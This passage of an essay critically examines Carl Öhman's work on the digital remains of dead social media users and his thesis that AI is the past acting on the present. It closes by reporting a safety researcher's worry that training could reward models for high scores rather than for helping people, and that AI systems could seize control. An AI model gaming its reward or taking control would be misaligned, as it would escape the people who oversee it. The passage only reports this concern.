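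Their main remedy for dependent communities is modelled on banking law, which puts special duties on banks whose failure would damage the whole economy. A regulator could classify a platform as a "systemically important technological institution", require it to plan for its own failure, and order it to keep essential services running while users move elsewhere. They also want the law to give the dead privacy rights. Until it does, they want Facebook to promise in its terms of service not to sell dead users' data against those users' interests.

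Two readers left sceptical comments under the article. One called Facebook "utterly non-essential" and expected its disappearance to cause only limited and temporary disruption. That may be true of Sweden or Britain, but it doesn't address the example of Laos. The other thought that Facebook's data over-represent some people and opinions, and would soon lose their value. The warning about bias is fair, though historians seldom have an unbiased source and would usually prefer a biased one to none. In predicting that the data would lose their value, the reader confuses commercial value with historical value, which tends to rise with age.

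### A heritage label for data

In 2019 Öhman and Watson called for decentralised control over digital remains. They argued, quoting George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, that whoever controls a society's records can influence how it understands itself. A year later Aggarwal and Öhman argued that if a bankrupt Facebook sold its archive in pieces, no single company would control it any longer, but the pieces would be worth much less to historians than the whole. The archive is the largest record of human behaviour there has ever been, and it is of interest partly because it covers so much of the world at once.

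They propose keeping the archive whole and sharing authority over it, on the model of UNESCO's list of world heritage sites. Öhman told Uppsala University that Egypt has the pyramids on its territory but may not demolish or rebuild them. Under a digital version of the label, a company would acknowledge that its archive matters to humanity and promise to preserve it, but could keep using the data for its business.

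The analogy fails in an important respect, because states that join the UNESCO convention accept duties toward heritage on their own territory and have reasons beyond revenue to care about it. Aggarwal and Öhman propose an agreement among companies, perhaps as informal as the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth. A profitable company could easily sign such an agreement, but the archive is in danger when the company is losing money, which is when a voluntary promise is least likely to be kept. The label would need the backing of a law, or of an institution with the money and the right to take over an abandoned archive.

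*The Afterlife of Data* (2024) makes the case for such institutions to general readers. Öhman begins with the Natufians, who lived in the Levant between 15,000 and 11,000 years ago and were among the first people to settle permanently. They buried their dead under their houses and kept some of the skulls indoors, covered in plaster and decorated with shells. He thinks people who live online are again living with their dead. He then discusses the informational corpse, the afterlife industry, and who owns the digital past. In a passage that The Spectator quotes, he writes that if industry alone decides, the question becomes "What parts of the past can we make money on?"

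In Shilton's summary of Öhman's answer, large platforms would adopt professional codes like those of museums, and more organisations would gain partial control over the archives. Groups of archivists and historians would decide what to keep in the long term, international heritage organisations would coordinate their work, and data protection law would give rights to the dead. Öhman compares the selection to how museums thin out their collections, with several kinds of expert having a say in what to remove.

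### Privacy and cost

One objection to preserving dead users' messages is that most people did not write them for historians. Some scholars, notably Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, think that digital systems should not keep data indefinitely. Twitter could offer its archive to the Library of Congress in 2010 because its posts were public, whereas many Facebook profiles are visible only to friends.

Aggarwal and Öhman accept that the interests of future generations will sometimes conflict with privacy, but deny that this is a reason to ignore those interests. They separate preservation from access, so that society could preserve the archive first and decide later who may read it. This works less well for a company that continues to use the data than for a state archive that seals its files for a century, and their own account of bankruptcy shows how quickly a sealed archive could change owners.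 Only deletion would fully protect the data from the buyers they warn of. Öhman could answer that deletion is irreversible, and that the people who would miss the data cannot object because they have not been born yet.

In the interview with Kasket, Öhman said that democratic institutions should discuss, among other questions, when it is worth breaching the privacy of the dead. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves his expert groups with a practical problem, because archivists cannot judge whether a private conversation is worth keeping unless a person or a program reads it.

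The other objection is cost, which Öhman himself raised when he told Kasket that free memorial profiles would probably not last. He sees the expense as a reason markets will fail to preserve the data. That is a good argument against leaving preservation to markets, but it doesn't show that anyone else will pay. Keeping only some of the profiles would reduce the cost, but someone would still have to choose among hundreds of millions of them. 421's reviewer adds that keeping such archives running has an environmental impact, which could become another obstacle.

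### How the book was received

*The Economist* put *The Afterlife of Data* among its best books of 2024, and *Nature* included it in its list of the year's best short reviews. The publisher's page also carries warm endorsements from Floridi and Kasket, but Floridi had supervised Öhman and Kasket had interviewed him. Several newspapers focused on the more intimate parts. *The Telegraph* described the book as mostly about chatbots of lost loved ones, although only one of its five chapters is about the afterlife industry. Both *The Telegraph* and *The Spectator* retold the story of a young man who found he could still race against his dead father's recorded laps in an old Xbox game.

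Shilton, writing in *Science*, took the politics more seriously and recommended the book for teaching. She also found it too sweeping in places, and doubted, for example, that anyone can confidently predict that platforms will let huge numbers of bots post indefinitely in the names of dead users. 421's reviewer thought the 2026 Spanish edition was already dated, because it relied heavily on Facebook and predicted interactive agents that have since arrived. The reviewer defended the choice of Facebook, because no other company has done as much to accommodate the dead, but considered the proposals vague and perhaps insufficient. Öhman says he wants to warn rather than offer solutions, but he also recommends institutions, a democratically governed archive, and pressure on politicians and companies.

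He had discussed the subject in public long before the book. After the Facebook study came out, he appeared on the American radio programme Science Friday with Candi Cann, who had written a book about online mourning, to discuss whether profiles are a dead person's property or their remains. According to Oxford Law Faculty's *'What if Facebook goes down?' ask Nikita Aggarwal and Carl Ohman* (2020), the *Guardian* also covered the platform failure paper. In the interview with Kasket, he said people often ask him what policy he proposes. He answered that a researcher's job is to formulate problems and hand them to the public, but then admitted that he was making a recommendation, since anyone who accepts that the data have several kinds of value cannot leave them entirely to the market.

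## AI as the past acting on the present

In Öhman's work on digital remains, the living hold the power. Companies can delete, sell or alter what dead people leave online, and the dead cannot object. In his work on AI, the power runs the other way. AI models learn from training data (recorded text, images and other material), which Öhman also regards as remains, and he argues that through AI the past gains power over the living. *We are Building Gods* (2024) makes the case for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Wherever there is AI there is memory* (2025) extends it to most modern AI. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

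1. Data are traces of past events.
2. Training combines these traces into a single system, which still consists of what remains of the past.
3. This system acts, and people treat it as a person.
4. Therefore, when the system acts, the past acts.

### Data, training and agency

Öhman takes his definition of data from Floridi, who defines a datum as a difference between two things, before anyone interprets it. A 1 in a computer's memory differs from a 0, and ink differs from blank paper. Something physical has to carry the difference, so Öhman infers that every datum is a trace, a mark left by an earlier event. He concludes that data not only describe the past but are the part of it that remains, much as a corpse is what remains of a person. Data need not be accurate to be traces. If someone writes down a falsehood about yesterday, the note is a trace of the moment of writing, not of yesterday's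 events.

Öhman calls training "synthesis". Developers select and clean huge archives, break the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and use them to set the model's internal numbers. They then tune the model, partly on people's ratings of its answers, which Öhman counts as another kind of data. According to leaked figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, and Öhman calculates that a person reading day and night would need nearly 100,000 years to read them all.

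Öhman compares the past to oil to show how it survives in a chatbot. Tiny sea creatures die and become crude oil, refineries turn the oil into petrol, and engines turn the petrol into movement. Öhman calls a car's speed a refined form of those creatures, because there is no one moment in the process when they cease to exist. He also borrows from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who followed a team of scientists studying a forest in the Amazon. Step by step, the scientists reduced the forest to charts, concepts and finally a diagram in a report. Latour held that the diagram is a tiny, portable piece of the forest, because an unbroken chain of reductions connects the two. Öhman thinks a similar but hidden chain connects a chatbot to the people whose words went into it.

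The third premise uses "agency" in a sense that does not require a mind, following Floridi's description of chatbots as "agency without intelligence", which Öhman adopts. Even a speed bump has a little agency, because it slows drivers down on behalf of the people who built it. A chatbot has far more, because it answers and people respond to it much as they would to a person. Öhman compares it to someone with permanent amnesia who can still answer questions about the past, or to muscle memory, in which years of practice shape a movement without the person recalling any one session. A program that finds a tumour in an X-ray is also a case of memory in this sense, which explains the title of the 2025 article.

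### A window or a mirror

The philosopher Shannon Vallor had already described AI as a mirror that reflects humanity's past. Öhman agrees that AI is not alien to humanity but thinks her metaphor is too weak. By his account, Vallor holds that the body people see in a mirror is not a body at all. He replies that the reflection is the real thing in reduced form. When you phone your mother, you hear her voice, not the phone's imitation of it. He thinks a model carries past people across time as a phone carries a living person across space. He therefore calls AI a window through which the past reaches into the present.

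The comparison with a telephone is doubtful. A mother on the telephone decides what to say, hears the reply and can correct a misunderstanding. A language model can produce sentences that nobody ever spoke, in answer to questions that the people whose words it was trained on never heard. It is more like an impressionist who has studied recordings of thousands of mothers, and few people would say that the mothers were speaking. Öhman accepts that a model's output need not match any historical document, and maintains only that its ability to act comes from the data.

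According to Öhman, Vallor's main concern is that the past was flawed and that AI can carry its injustices into relations between groups today. His own concern is the balance of power between past and present people, whatever the past was like. He says critics of AI usually ask whether machines will dominate people or whether some people will use machines to dominate others, and he adds a conflict between generations.

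### Why Öhman compares AI to gods

Öhman uses an anthropological definition of a god as the personified authority of a group through time, since language models are plainly not immortal beings outside time and space. He relies on the French sociologist Émile Durkheim's work on the totems of Aboriginal Australians, which were plants or animals that represented a community. People experienced the totem as a powerful, independent being. Durkheim thought they were feeling the force of their own group, because its members had invested their trust and loyalty in a common object.

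Öhman combines this with an older theory, associated with Herbert Spencer, that gods began as ancestors. As the dead grew more distant, people stopped remembering them as individuals and merged them into one figure with the authority of them all. A language model also merges countless people into one voice, and its users mistake that voice for something outside humanity.

The comparison lets Öhman apply centuries of arguments against religion to AI, but it fails in an important respect. A totem has power only while the group believes in it, so a critic can end its rule by convincing the believers that the power was always theirs. A chatbot can still write a working program for someone who is sure it consists of old web pages. The historical half of the comparison is also uncertain, and Öhman himself says early anthropologists "speculated" that religion grew out of ancestor worship.

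Other scholars have noticed the religious side of people's attitudes to AI. O'Hara and Vaughan (2026) use the word "GPTheology" for treating ChatGPT and similar models as semi-divine oracles. In the University of Michigan's *Worshiping at the altar of AI*, the anthropologist Webb Keane warns that people may give AI moral power and then find that it only mirrors them. Both claims are about how people perceive AI. Öhman also thinks the technical process that produces a model resembles the social process that produced gods.

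The thesis of Öhman's second book, *Gods of Data: An Atheist Critique of AI*, is that AI is the past acting on the present. In Stockholm University's announcement of a seminar in September 2025, he called the book forthcoming and offered this view as an alternative to thinking of AI systems as synthetic minds, parrots or mirrors. He was still working on the book in October 2025. The Young Academy of Sweden gives no publisher or date for it, and Berlin Science Week's 2026 profile mentions only *The Afterlife of Data*, so it may well not have come out by then.

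### Models that learn by trial and error

Öhman exempts some AI from the argument. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games to copy. In a footnote, he also exempts rule-based systems and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and favours those that earn a high score.

This exemption now applies well beyond board games, because the leading language models combine both kinds of learning. Developers first train them on human text. Then they have the models repeatedly attempt problems in mathematics and programming, and reinforce whatever leads to an answer that passes an automatic check. No human wrote the successful attempts, which can include proofs that no mathematician had found.

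Öhman could reply that a model's own attempts are data too, because each is a trace of an event. The same is true of AlphaGo Zero's games, though, so he would then have no reason to exempt it. He would also be changing what he means by the past, since no person played those games. If he counts only traces of human activity, his argument applies strongly to models' language, which comes from people, and less to skills they acquired by trial and error. He leaves open the question of synthetic data, which is training material generated by other models.

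This weakens Öhman's argument less than it might seem to, because he writes about matters in which developers depend more on human writing and ratings. A computer can check a proof, but it can't check an answer about whether a couple should separate or how a judge should read an old statute.

### Made of the past or acting for it

Even if a model consists entirely of the past, it may not act for the past. In Öhman's own oil example, dead plankton supply the energy, but the driver decides where the car goes. Living people also do much of the steering of a chatbot. A company chooses which data to keep and which answers to reward, and users choose what to ask. Öhman acknowledges the developers' work but describes it as refinement. That description doesn't fit a company that trains its model to refuse a request many people on the web would answer, because the refusal comes from the company's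 own recent decision.

"The agency of the past" could mean that a model's abilities come from people who lived earlier, which is true of most models and fairly harmless. It could also mean that those people's wishes prevail today, and only then would "tyranny" be the right word. But people in the past disagreed about nearly everything. A model trained on the writing of both slaveholders and abolitionists can't fulfill the wishes of both, and which group it resembles depends partly on choices its developers make today.

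People also consist of the past in this loose sense. A judge learned to speak from her parents and studied law from books by people who may be dead. If that made her decisions theirs, nobody would ever act in the present. Öhman therefore has to name something that people can do and models can't. He also admits that he has not solved the logical puzzle that a piece of the past that is here now seems no longer to be in the past.

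### The judge and the chain novel

Öhman's longest example comes from the law. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared judges to novelists writing a chain novel, in which each writes a chapter and passes the book on. Each novelist must respect the earlier chapters, but when they conflict, she has to decide what matters most. If a gentle character was once inexplicably cruel, she may disregard the episode for the sake of the whole novel. Judges likewise have to respect statutes and earlier rulings, but they interpret them in the way that best serves the present community. Öhman calls this a balance of power between generations, because living people decide the meaning of laws that were often written by people now dead.

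Suppose a statute from the 1970s forbids recording a conversation without consent, and a court must decide whether it covers a phone assistant that listens all day. Every precedent is about tape recorders. Dworkin's judge would ask what the ban was for and which reading best serves that purpose today. Now suppose she instead adopts whatever reading an AI system trained on the case law recommends. Past parliaments and judges already supply the statute and the precedents. If Öhman is right about AI, the past now also chooses between the readings, so that "the past interprets itself". He thinks this would be a loss even if earlier generations had been morally flawless and the AI had no bias, and he calls it "irrelevant" whether the system's decisions are more accurate.

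A defendant might not agree. If the system would convict fewer innocent people than human judges do, then more innocent people would go to prison so that the present generation could keep deciding for itself. Öhman's claim is more plausible for questions like the one about the phone assistant, where people dispute what a correct answer would be. Dworkin also offers Öhman uncertain support, because he thought that hard cases usually have right answers. To explain how a judge should look for them, Dworkin imagined Hercules, a judge of superhuman ability who could fit all the law into the best scheme of principles. An AI system that could do this would resemble Hercules more than any human judge does.

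It isn't obvious that an AI system reflects an older past than a human judge does. A 65-year-old judge may have studied law forty years ago, while the system's data may include last year's rulings.

Öhman's objection to judges who stop judging is stronger. The warning is good, but it doesn't depend on what AI is made of, because a judge who signed whatever a living consultant put in front of her would also have stopped judging.

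### Innovation and beginning

In an undated essay for IAI TV, *AI isn't the future, it will trap us in the past*, Öhman applies the point to society as a whole. He says AI ethics has spent at least a decade on the biases that models inherit from the past. In his view, the dominance of the past would be dangerous because it would stall people's capacity to begin, even if AI were unbiased, fair, transparent and aligned with "human values", and made everyone better off and more equal.

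The political theorist Hannah Arendt used "beginning" to mean the human ability to start something that the past does not dictate. Öhman distinguishes this from innovation. He is more optimistic than many of his colleagues that AI will become genuinely innovative. He mentions its successes with protein structures and mathematical theorems, and thinks it may one day make interesting art. But he doesn't regard any of this as beginning in Arendt's sense.

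Öhman explains the difference through a parable by Kafka, in which the past pushes a man forward and the future pushes him back. Arendt thought that tradition had long made this position bearable. Now that tradition has lost its authority, people have to keep a space open between the two forces, and Öhman thinks her idea of action is the most useful for this. In *The Human Condition*, Arendt describes action as something people do among others that shows who they are and has results nobody controls.

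Öhman grants that AI may innovate in ways nobody could foresee, so unpredictability alone can't distinguish beginning from innovation. On Arendt's account, the difference seems to lie in the person who acts and has to live with what follows. If an AI system drafted a constitution, the draft might then be an innovation, and the citizens who argued over it and voted for it would still have begun something. They would lose the capacity to begin only if they approved such drafts as a matter of course.

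Öhman's claim about aligned AI also has a gap. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend or value, and many people value running their own lives. A system that respected this value would leave the important decisions to them. An AI that took away people's capacity to begin would therefore not be well aligned, unless people had stopped caring about that capacity. Öhman seems to fear that they will stop caring, since he expects them to give it up willingly.

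### The couple with a 98% chance of disaster

The clearest case is a thought experiment he described on a podcast in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *We buy a sense of security from machines*. A young couple are in love but have begun to argue because their values differ. They ask an AI relationship coach whether to stay together. It has their DNA, their childhood photographs and everything they have written or searched for, and its developers have trained it on data from millions of similar couples. It tells them that there is a 98% probability of disaster and that they should break up today, and it has already found them better partners.

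Öhman stipulates that the system is right, and says current AI ethics gives the couple no rational reason to disobey. That is too strong, since Floridi himself, with Josh Cowls, included autonomy among five principles for AI in 2019. But nobody is forcing the couple to follow the advice, so they already have autonomy in the ordinary sense. Öhman thinks they instead risk losing faith in themselves and their relationship. Love involves risk, and he argues that people become who they are through belief and courage. The 2024 article draws on the Swedish philosopher Martin Hägglund, who holds that people can be devoted only to what they could lose.

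People usually lose nothing of this kind by taking good advice. A hiker who turns back after an accurate avalanche warning misses a walk but is no less brave. The couple's decision is different because it is partly about what sort of people they want to be, which a probability can't settle. They could still stay after hearing the forecast, since about two in a hundred such couples avoid disaster. But they can't assume that effort will save them, because the millions of couples in the data presumably include many who tried hard. They could also leave, which may take courage too. They give up what Öhman wants to protect if they merely obey the machine, but not if they use its forecast to decide for themselves.

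He makes the same argument about apps that tell parents, in real time, how to settle a conflict with their child. Sigmund Freud regarded belief in God as a refusal to grow up, a wish for a father who always has the right answer. Öhman thinks that AI could become the real parent in families that use these apps, while the adults come to see themselves as its children. But unlike two lovers, who risk their own happiness, a father who ignores good advice to feel like an adult is risking his daughter's.

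Öhman says people are handing over control of their lives, their courage and "ultimately ourselves" to machines. He does not expect a violent takeover. Safety researchers such as Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, worry that AI systems could seize control, because training may reward models for high scores rather than for helping people. Both could be right, and a society that had already stopped questioning its AI advisers would find it harder to notice such a takeover.
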